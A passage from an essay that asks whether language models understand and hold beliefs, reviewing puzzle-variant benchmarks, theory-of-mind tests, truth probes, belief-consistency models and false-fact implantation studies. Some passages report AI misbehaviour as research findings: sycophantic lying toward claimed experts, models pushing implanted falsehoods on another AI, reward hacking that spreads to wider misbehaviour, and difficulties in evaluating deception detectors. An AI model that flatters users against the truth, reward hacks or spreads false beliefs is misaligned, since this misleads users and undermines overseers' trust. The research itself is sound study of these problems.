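The phrase "is enough" is the weak point of the first premise, because nearly every task has auxiliary demands. The tower question, for example, also requires noticing that the station isn't in orbit. Even typing errors in a question add a demand, and in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) they cut the accuracy of GPT-5.4's thinking mode by nearly 15 percentage points.

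Grzankowski and colleagues add that the argument depends on how finely we define the capacity. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If we count that discomfort as part of believing, a model without it has no beliefs, but on a loose enough definition, even a chess computer has beliefs. Similarly, a judge has to decide which features of human performance are part of understanding before treating a departure from them as disqualifying.

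It is also unclear what makes a problem new. Changing the names in a familiar story hardly makes it new, so a model that passes the renamed version may still be relying on the original. Nobody has established how much has to change for a problem to count as new. People also do better on problems with familiar wording.

The last step compares understanding with a rival explanation. When a model is given altered versions of famous problems, the obvious rival is that it recalls a stored answer. This hypothesis predicts both a low score and that the wrong answers will be the correct answers to the original problems.

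### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 new variants with different answers, many of them much easier than the originals. Leading models got almost all the originals right. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

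Some of the errors look like recall. In one familiar puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, since they must be dead. In the variant, they haven't eaten for three days, but models from all three companies still said the lions would be dead, or at least too weak to hurt him.

Other variants are less convincing. In one original problem, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random and start walking along an edge. The chance that two collide is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. The models answered 3/4, but one first wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". A student might also assume the examiner had made a mistake. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state in their abstract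 that models do much worse than humans on the variants, but they report no scores from people who took the test.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested both people and language models in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles and wrote a second version of each, changing a few words to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the 60 items ten times. A hundred people answered six items each, on paper and with no time limit.

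| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

People and models made opposite mistakes, which their similar overall scores don't show. On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. People more often missed the trick in a genuine riddle.

To check for memorisation, the researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The model that recalled most reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. If the models had worked out every answer afresh, memorising the original should not have made them worse at solving the altered version. This is the best evidence in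 either study that models were relying on recall instead of reasoning.

The models knew many of the original riddles by heart, while most of the people apparently didn't, and the researchers excluded the few answers from people who said they did. Someone who has never heard the riddle about the horse called Friday has no memorized answer to resist when the riddle is altered. The comparison therefore isn't evidence that people would have done better in the same position. A fairer test would teach people the original riddles first and give them the altered ones a week later.

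The models also answered with their extended reasoning turned off, so the study measures their quick answers. Their results still differed a good deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% right overall and usually did not answer as if there were a trick when there was none, while every other model made that mistake in more than a third of the altered riddles.

*MemoReason* (2026) gave models documents about real facts and matching documents about invented ones, with questions that required the same reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 15.7% on the invented facts, but the wrong answers rarely matched the real facts, so simple recall of answers doesn't explain the difference. The models evidently reasoned better about familiar material, as people often do.

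### Theory of mind before and after small changes

The best-known dispute over altered problems concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief stories, in which a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. The child then has to say where the character will look for it. A child who says "where she left it" has distinguished where the character believes the object is from where it is now.

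Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the early results. Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a wide range of published tests. It did as well as people on false-belief tests and better on irony tests, but many of the tests were probably in its training data. On tasks that another group wrote from scratch, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

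The psychologist Tomer Ullman had already raised a more basic objection in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In the standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. When GPT-3.5 had to fill in what Sam believes is in the bag, it still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability. But when the text went on to say that she was delighted because she loved eating a certain food, and the model had to fill in the food, it gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. So the model didn't consistently treat Sam as mistaken, even within one story.

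*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) looked for the cause by changing the story in small steps. One change stated outright that someone looking at the bag could see what was in it. Spelling out such implications removed many of the errors, which suggests that the models often failed to connect transparency with seeing, but could work out the belief once they had that connection. A sceptic can reply that knowing who can see what is part of theory of mind. Whether it is depends on how finely the capacity is defined, but the experiment still identifies the missing step, which could not be identified from the original failure alone.

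More recent models do much better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote two new stories for each of seven kinds of alteration based on Ullman's, since newer models might have trained on his stories. They tested four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude. On the ten stories covering five of the seven kinds, these models earned between 8.5 and 10 points out of 10. Claude earned all 10, but only 7 with its reasoning turned off. On the four stories covering the other two kinds, GPT-5 earned two half points and the other models earned nothing.

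In one of those stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it to a suitcase and goes out. The question is where Adu will look when he comes home. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and chose the chest. The intended answer seems to depend on the flower being in plain view, so that Adu would see it as he walked in. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the difference is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. They may be right, but they didn't test the stories on people, so it isn't clear how many people would also choose the chest.

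The study also shows a model correcting itself. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "Nike shoes". Without its reasoning, Claude said that Jake would read the label and believe that the box held shoes. Asked only "Why?", it changed its answer, because Jake had packed the box and written the label himself. de Haan and colleagues gave half marks for this and concluded that the model could solve the problem but didn't reliably find the solution. The question "Why?" may also have worked as a hint that the answer was wrong. Asking it after right answers too would show whether the model changes those as readily.

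These models date from 2025. In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still described frontier models' performance on such tests as brittle, but anyone who cites Ullman's popcorn bag against a current model is using a result that largely no longer holds for newer models.

### What people do with altered problems

Researchers often assume that people would pass the altered test. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) checked two such assumptions in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*. The task was to judge whether a sentence followed from a passage. Earlier researchers had found that models did this about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with appropriate ones, and took this as a sign that models didn't use instructions as people do.

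People also did well with irrelevant instructions. When a remark such as "Single-family zoning is bad" replaced the instruction, they ignored it and judged whether one text followed from the other. But when the instruction asked for something else, such as whether the two texts shared many words, people did what it asked, and most of the models didn't. GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern. Of the two supposed signs of misunderstanding, only the failure to switch tasks when instructed was a real difference between people and most of the models.

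Studdiford and Lupyan provide the fullest comparison of people and models on everyday problems. Each participant answered 55 questions from a set of 433, many of which differed by a single word. When asked whether coffee on a table gets warmer or colder when Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people said colder. Fewer than 1% said so when "stew" replaced "coffee". People were also twice as likely to think that the table would get wet if the empty container knocked over was a teapot rather than a jar. The models' answers shifted with the wording in similar ways.

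The direction of the question also affected how well people did. The people who struggled to say what would happen to soup on the table could usually reason backwards. When told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, they worked out that it had been on the table. If a model had shown this pattern, a critic might well have said it didn't understand how stoves work.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They point out that judging people by the standard often applied to models would imply that people don't really reason either. They accept that people can also reason abstractly, since someone who gets a question wrong can reconsider it and see the mistake.

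Some of the human "errors" may not be errors, though. People expect what they are told to be relevant, so someone who hears that there is stew on the table and that Ali turned on the stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. That could explain why almost everyone gave the same "wrong" answer. The same explanation could apply to the models, which learned from text by writers who rarely mention irrelevant details.

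The study has other limits. The participants were online workers choosing between two options, and they couldn't ask what a question meant. The paper gives the size of the retested group as 70 in one place and 49 in another. The resemblance to people is weaker for the strongest models. The results are good evidence that sensitivity to wording is compatible with understanding stoves and teapots, but they don't show that every model with this sensitivity understands them as people do.

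### Errors that don't count against people

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. After studying a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many people confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. In a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This judgment, known as the conjunction fallacy, can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

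Nobody concludes from these mistakes that people don't know the story of Noah, have no memory or can't judge probabilities, because we have better explanations. The question about Moses sounds so much like the familiar one that it brings up the familiar answer. Related words make people think of "sleep", and they mistake thinking of the word for having seen it. Linda's description fits a feminist so well that people judge the fit instead of the probability. We also have plenty of other evidence that people have these capacities. For example, they say Noah when asked who built the ark.

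Grzankowski and colleagues compare the Moses illusion with a mistake that models make. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of his injured son, "I can't operate, that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when the riddle said that the mother had died or that the surgeon was a man. In the Moses illusion, people likewise answer a question as if it were the familiar one it resembles.

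The comparison shows that this kind of error isn't enough to establish a lack of understanding. It doesn't show that the model understands, because the judge still needs the kinds of evidence about the model that we already have about people. If a model answers wrongly but can then say who died in the crash and what follows about the surgeon, it has made a slip. The problem is more serious if it keeps answering "the mother" after being asked to reread the riddle.

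An error can also count against a person's understanding, even when many people make it. A student on a probability course who has seen the proof and still insists that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller doesn't understand the probability of conjunctions.

### Successes that stored answers can't explain

Recall can explain a success only if there was an answer to recall. In October 2026, AI systems solved a problem that had no existing answer. It concerns 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition offers three options, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", and at least one must hold. Trying every combination of values takes 2ⁿ attempts.

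Researchers had found faster methods, but in all of them the exponent still grew in proportion to *n*. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that no method can avoid this. Its formal version is that, for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm solves every case in time 2^(δ*n*). Lecture notes from MIT treat the hypothesis as a conjecture and set out to explain why people believe it.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time, divided by *n*, approaches zero as *n* grows. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Ten days later, OpenAI released its own refutation, with a computer-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within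 days.

The training text can't have contained this result, and much of it supported the opposite conclusion. A model that merely repeated the most common opinion would have defended the hypothesis. Like every mathematician, the model that produced this result presumably drew on published techniques.

If a doctoral student had found the algorithm, nobody would suggest that she had memorised it. We would credit her with a deep understanding of 3-SAT, unless we suspected that someone had helped her or she had got lucky. We can fairly raise the same two suspicions about a model.

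Anthropic gives more detail about an earlier result that bears on both suspicions, a new lower bound connected with the Riemann zeta function. A staff member who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved, and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks.

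The person who gave the prompts can't have supplied the mathematics, but luck is harder to assess. Opening a lock by trying 650 keys doesn't require understanding locks. A theorem has far too many possible proofs to try blindly, however, so a system that finds one in a few thousand steps must be good at choosing what to try. Mathematicians also try many ideas that fail. A judge could learn more by asking the model which step of its proof would fail under a weaker assumption, as an examiner would ask a student in an oral exam. The credit would belong to the whole system of copies and programs unless one copy could answer such questions alone.

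On an ability-based account, this kind of result is close to the best possible evidence of understanding, though only for that area of mathematics. It is strong but indirect evidence on a model-based account.

ARC-AGI-3 tests a broader ability, using small game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and ARC Prize verified the result. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

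The gap of almost 30 points between Astra's two scores matters, because an adapted setup might remove an irrelevant obstacle or solve part of the problem for the model. But even 70.3% is a very large change in eight months. Results on similar puzzles suggest that it would also be a respectable score for one person. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), forty people attempted up to 75 visual puzzles that required inferring a rule from examples. Only 8% of the puzzles were solved at the first attempt by more than 90% of participants, and almost nobody solved some of the puzzles. The statement that people can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean that each person can solve them all.

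A person who did this well would show that they can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. The examiner wouldn't award a physics mark for it, but would have less reason to suspect that the person's good physics answers came from memory alone. The same goes for the model, though its developers may have trained it on many similar games. Such practice would make a person's score less impressive too.

### A rule for both candidates

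The examiner should start with the score, but two candidates with the same score can deserve different verdicts. Suppose the examiner sets 20 standard questions on free fall and 20 altered ones, such as the question about the tower. Candidate A gets all the standard questions and 10 of the altered ones right, and 9 of A's 10 errors repeat the standard answer. Candidate B gets 15 of each right, and all of B's errors are on questions that require long division. Both score 30 out of 40, but A seems to have relied on remembered answers, while B seems to understand free fall and to be bad at arithmetic.

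The examiner should then test these explanations. If B gets the same questions right with a calculator, arithmetic caused the errors. If A does just as badly when the altered questions look nothing like the standard ones, A's trouble goes beyond familiar wording. If A does well on those, the familiar wording probably misled A, as it does in the question about Moses.

Finally, the examiner should ask both candidates to check all their answers, without saying which are wrong. A candidate who corrects the mistakes and keeps the right answers has shown more understanding than the first score suggested. One who changes right and wrong answers equally often is only reacting to the request. The examiner can then ask a few new questions to see whether the correction lasts. If A now notices the tower but is fooled by a station hanging from a cable, A has learned only one more answer. The examiner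 can do all of this without knowing which candidate is the student.

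## Testing for belief

Suppose both candidates say that astronauts on the tower would stand on its floor. The examiner can mark this correct and still wonder whether either of them believes it. A student who privately thinks there is no gravity in space may have learned which answer examiners expect. An assertion expresses a belief only if the speaker is in a state that also affects such things as how they answer related questions, how they act when something depends on the answer, and whether they stick to it when someone objects. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, nearly every theory of belief explains this state as some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, and on any of these theories one correct answer is weak evidence of belief.

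With people, researchers can make something depend on the answer by paying for it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two standard methods. One is to offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, which reveals which of the two the person thinks more likely. The other asks for a probability, *x*, and pays according to the Brier score: 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim turns out to be true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. Someone whose real degree of belief is *p* can then expect to receive

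*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²)

The slope of this expression is 2(*p* − *x*), so the expected payment is highest when *x* = *p*, meaning the announced probability matches the one actually believed. If *p* is 0.6, announcing 60% earns 76 cents on average, while announcing 90% earns 67 cents.

Nobody can pay a model, and it isn't clear that a model would care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein add that models do little except produce text and don't plan far ahead, so they recommend looking inside the models instead. Their point about planning is now out of date, since a system that spends a day and a half coordinating 60 copies of itself to work on a theorem gives an observer plenty of behaviour to interpret. But the problem with rewards remains, and researchers can still inspect a model in ways they can't inspect a student.

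### Four conditions, and whether people meet them

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation inside a model should meet to count as belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

The first condition is accuracy, meaning that what the representation marks as true should mostly be true, at least on questions where the model ought to know the answer. They argue that beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model succeeds, and that false beliefs rarely would. They also cite Davidson's principle of charity, which says that to interpret someone who speaks an unknown language, we have to start by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, though not about harder questions, such as monetary policy. People probably meet this condition on everyday matters, but we partly assume that they do because we couldn't interpret them otherwise.

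Coherence requires that the representation not mark both a claim and its negation as true, and that rewording a claim not change the result. Coherence should also extend to combined claims, so that a method for reading the model's belief that Paris is in France also works for "Paris is in France and Proust was French". People are only roughly coherent. For example, many people judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and ask only that a model be coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful, though they don't say how coherent that is.

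A representation is uniform if it marks truth in the same way whatever the subject. Researchers want uniformity because it lets them train a method for measuring belief on questions with known answers, then use it on questions where they don't know what the model believes. Examiners give students credit even though nobody has shown that a student's brain marks truths of geography and arithmetic in the same way.

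The remaining condition, use, requires the model's output to depend on the representation as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain. If researchers altered the model's activations so that it represented "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then recommended a newspaper, the representation would meet the condition. With people, we have to change the belief by ordinary means, such as telling someone that the umbrella has a hole. People usually act on their beliefs, and I expect any examiner would recognise the exceptions.

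People appear to do well on accuracy and use and fairly well on coherence, but we don't know whether they satisfy uniformity. If having beliefs required uniformity, we wouldn't know whether people have beliefs. Uniformity makes more sense as a requirement for a good measuring instrument, and Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic. A model that kept track of truth in several ways would be harder to measure, but that isn't a reason to deny that it has beliefs.

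### Truth probes

The usual way to look for such a representation is a truth probe. Researchers give a model many statements that they know to be true or false, record its activations at the end of each one, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the most common version, the probe calculates

Pr(true) = σ(*w* · *h*)

where *h* is the list of activations after subtracting their average, *w* is a list of weights that the probe learns, and σ turns any number into a probability. The list *w* defines a direction in the space of possible activations, the "truth direction". Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

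Early probes did well on the statements their designers chose. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that two of the best-known methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. One training set had statements like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, adding negations cut accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

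Earlier probes failed partly because of which layers researchers had examined. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at each of the 32 layers of a version of Llama 3.1. They scored each probe by how often it rated a true statement above a false one, so that 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both types of sentence. For arithmetic, probes could detect truth only in even later layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025)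 suggests that success with negation may also depend more on the model than on the type of probe.

Other failures are harder to attribute to the choice of layer. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typing errors to statements, put them in Yoda's word order, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements instead of reusing probes trained on the originals. The more unusual the wording was for the model, the worse the probes separated true from false, even for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. The models' own true-or-false judgments also got worse, so the probes weren't the only problem. These results count against coherence, although the study didn't test people on the same altered statements.

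In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested uniformity and use together. In a 70-billion-weight Llama model, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics, worked well on the others. But nearly all of them failed on sycophantic lying, where a model answered a science or mathematics question one way, then switched when a user who claimed expertise preferred another answer. They scored about 0.55 on these cases. A probe trained on every kind of case at once did well on all of them, so a general truth direction does exist. However, pushing the activations along this direction made the model slightly worse at favouring correct answers, while pushing along directions specific to one subject made it better. The model therefore did not seem to use the most uniform representation they found.

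A probe can also pick up which answer is expected instead of which is true. Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. Their factuality probe then rated false answers to basic science questions above true ones. Gemma's beliefs about science had presumably not changed, so they trained a better probe with opposite-day conversations included. That probe's readings still reversed in a conversation about consciousness, on questions about that topic. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats this instability as a general problem, because models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

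When a probe fails, the model may have no stable belief, or the probe may have learned to detect something else. Success is stronger evidence of belief if the probe also handles negation and new subjects, and if changing the activations it reads also changes the model's output. No probe yet meets all of these conditions consistently.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Researchers can also test for belief without examining activations, by checking whether a model's answers fit together as a believer's would. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts with a case, such as the medical profile of a 70-year-old man, and a yes-or-no question that the profile leaves open, such as whether he has chronic kidney disease.

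The model answers 16 questions about the case, each in a separate prompt. Three ask how likely the disease is: as a number, on a five-point scale and as a choice of ranges. The other thirteen ask for decisions. One simply asks whether to screen the man. The other twelve are four matched sets of three. In one set, the model must

- screen him if the probability of disease is at least one third,
- decide whether to screen him if missing the disease is twice as costly as an unnecessary test, and
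- accept or decline a bet that gains two points if he has the disease and loses one if he doesn't.

Someone who only wants the best average result should answer all three the same way, because yes is the better answer to each when the probability is above one third.

Smolin and Wilder then suppose that a single hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, stands for how strongly the model believes that the man has the disease. The probability it reports should equal *z* on average, with some noise. For a yes-or-no question, the chance that it says yes, written *a* = 1, follows

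logit Pr(*a* = 1) = α + β logit(*z*)

Here logit(*p*) is ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], the logarithm of the odds. Each question has its own α, which sets how readily the model says yes, and its own β, which sets how sharply the answer depends on *z*. Only *z* changes from case to case. β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. Without restrictions like these, one number could encode any pattern of answers, so every pattern would pass the test.

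They use most of the cases to estimate α and β for each question. For each remaining case, they infer *z* from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others. They first predict the thirteen decisions from the three likelihood judgments, then predict the judgments from the decisions.

Suppose a speaker says there is a 60% chance that the man has the disease but declines the bet, even though it would gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average. Judging by this one bet, the speaker seems not to mean what they said. But suppose that over hundreds of patients they usually take the bet when they put the probability above 75% and decline it below that. With β = 4 and α = −4.39, the formula gives a 6% chance of accepting when *z* is 0.6, 50% when it is 0.75 and 99% when it is 0.9. This speaker dislikes betting, but one number still predicts both what they say and what they do. If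 their bets had nothing to do with their stated probabilities, no value of *z* would predict both, and we would have much less reason to say that the 60% expressed a belief.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. Besides kidney disease, the domains were Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For the most capable models, concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, was between about 0.8 and 0.95. Guessing would give 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60–90% of the variation in these models' answers. The fit was much worse for less capable models.

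The strongest models remained predictable when the researchers estimated the formula on two domains and applied it to the third, or did the same with the three ways of framing a decision. Their stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. Weaker models showed framing effects that the strongest models mostly didn't. For example, weaker models often demanded a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that didn't involve one.

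This is the best behavioural evidence so far that some models have something like degrees of belief, and it answers part of the worry that their answers are too unstable to reveal any. But it isn't conclusive. A short program could calculate a risk score from age and blood pressure, compare it with the threshold in each question, and fit the formula almost perfectly, yet few people would say it believes anything about the patient. An interpretationist can reply, as Dennett did about thermostats, that the program's own risk formula predicts its answers just as well as attributing beliefs to it would. We have no such short formula for a language model, and the same model also had to handle Werewolf. Still, a good fit alone can't distinguish the model from the program, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

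In two of the models in the experiment, the reasoning that a model happened to write first explained about half the variation in its stated probabilities for the same case. This favours attributing at least part of the belief to the conversation.

### When people's words and actions disagree

Smolin and Wilder point out that people are incoherent in all the same ways. They tested no people, but framing effects are easy to find. Patients often favor a treatment more when they hear how many people survive it than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. Few people would conclude that these patients have no beliefs about the treatment.

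People can also act against what they sincerely assert. Someone may quote the statistics showing that flying is safer than driving and then drive all day to avoid a flight. We might say that they believe it but are afraid, or that they only half believe it. Their other behaviour helps us decide, since fear is the better explanation if they tell their children to fly, but we should doubt that they fully believe it if they beg their children to drive as well.

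A model that gives up its answer when a self-described mathematician disagrees should be tested in the same way. It may still believe its first answer and be trying to please the user, or it may have changed its mind, since deferring to an expert is often reasonable. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on such cases could detect when the model had switched, and concluded that models represent their own sycophancy. But sincere deference might also be detectable in the activations. The examiner could ask the model to use the result in a calculation for somebody else, just as we look at what the nervous traveller tells their children.

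A study that gave people Smolin and Wilder's test would need to deal with at least four problems:

- **Workload.** Sixteen questions about each of 500 cases is 8,000 answers. Forty cases would still be 640 answers, which one person might manage over several weeks.
- **Memory.** The model answers each question without seeing its other answers. A person who remembers saying 60% can make the bet match, so the researchers should mix up the cases and leave days between questions about the same one.
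- **Knowledge.** Doctors should judge the patients, and experienced players the games of Werewolf. Otherwise the study would compare knowledgeable models with people who are guessing.
- **Stakes.** People may bet differently with real money. Only a version with imaginary points would match what the models did, but a paid version would show how much the stakes matter.

The researchers would also have to fit the formula to each person separately, because averaging could hide individuals whose answers aren't coherent at all. Until someone does this, we can say that GPT-5.6 Terra is more coherent than Gemma 3 4B, but not how either compares with a doctor.

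### Implanting a false fact

It is hard to tell whether a model believes something true, because it might be repeating what most people write. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching the model something false and observing what happens. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Some were plausible, such as that a golfer had turned down a contract. Others were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

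The researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim in a model: writing it into the prompt as persuasively as possible, editing the weights that seemed to store the original fact, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that took the claim for granted. They looked for three signs of real belief.

The first test was whether a model used a newly taught false claim in related tasks. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models taught by prompting or by training on documents usually passed, except when the practical tasks involved absurd claims. Models taught by editing their weights mostly failed.

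The second test was whether the model would stand by the claim when challenged. The researchers told the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked for its real opinion, had it look for errors in a text that assumed the claim, and made it argue with another AI for four turns. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often abandoned it. Models trained on the documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the other AI to accept it. Making one of these trained models reason for longer had almost no effect.

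Finally, the researchers compared how the model internally represented the implanted claims and known truths. Ordinary truth probes usually classified the claims as true after either prompting or training. A stricter probe, designed to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths, still picked out most of the falsehoods, missing only the most plausible. Slocum and colleagues note that this doesn't show the model disbelieved them, since the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

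The false law of gravity is the most useful case for an examiner. The trained model used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly said it was false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. An examiner who set only problems would have concluded that the model firmly believed the wrong law, while one who asked only for criticism would have concluded that it believed the right one. The model probably had no settled belief about the matter, and I think we would say the same of a student who did this.

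Two later studies give more reason for caution. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model to treat whatever appeared in a special part of its prompt as something it already knew. On simple questions about claims it had never trained on, its "belief rate" rose from 0.09 to 0.86 as the number of training claims grew to 10,000. The measure counts an answer only if it acts on the claim without mentioning the prompt. The untrained model scored low partly because it acted on claims but said where they came from. We wouldn't normally treat that as evidence against belief in a person, since someone who says "my doctor told me" usually believes the doctor. The trained model also gave in to pushback more often than models trained separately on each claim.

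Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that behaviour can't show whether the model believes a claim or has only learned to follow it. They therefore translated the model's activations into associated words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These appeared when the original model was given a false claim, but hardly ever in the trained model. This suggests that the trained model wasn't privately rejecting what it said, though the evidence comes from one measure on small models.

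Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied an attitude instead of a fact. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable, and the models then spoke of it favourably. Earlier work had found that models that learn to reward hack can start to behave badly in unrelated ways, apparently because they associate it with bad behaviour in general. A deeply held new attitude should have broken this association, but the models still misbehaved widely after learning to reward hack. Their statements about reward hacking were therefore a poor predictor of how learning to do it would change them.

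None of these researchers ran the tests on people. Deliberately teaching students false physics would be hard to justify, but researchers could use misconceptions that students already have. They could find students who think there is no gravity in space, ask them to estimate how fast a satellite must travel, and then argue with them for four turns. The results would need a baseline, because people and models may also give up true beliefs under pressure. If a model abandons a false claim as readily as it abandons the boiling point of water, it has a general tendency to give in, so abandoning the false claim is only weak evidence about whether the model believed it.

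### Whether belief has to aim at truth

All these tests assume that a model's internal states could be beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) set out an objection that applies even if those states represent the world. They argue that a belief is defective simply because it is false. Someone who doesn't run the kitchen of a French restaurant but believes they do has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines running one has not. Pre-training adjusts a model's states to predict text, so a state that represents the world wrongly but predicts the text well is working as it should. On this argument, states adjusted in this way can't be beliefs, even when they are accurate.

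The objection also threatens coherence as a test for belief. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster can be neither rational nor irrational. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, whereas internet text is full of them, so a system meant to model that text has no obvious reason to be consistent.

Hofweber and colleagues think the objection succeeds against models that have only had pre-training, but that other models could escape it in three ways. Developers can reward truthful answers in post-training, connect the model to cameras or other sources of perception, or select training text because it is true. Each can give the model's internal states the function of being true. Coherence then follows, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

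If a model does have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring their strength from its probabilities for answering the question "Is it the case that *p*?":

credence in *p* = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)]

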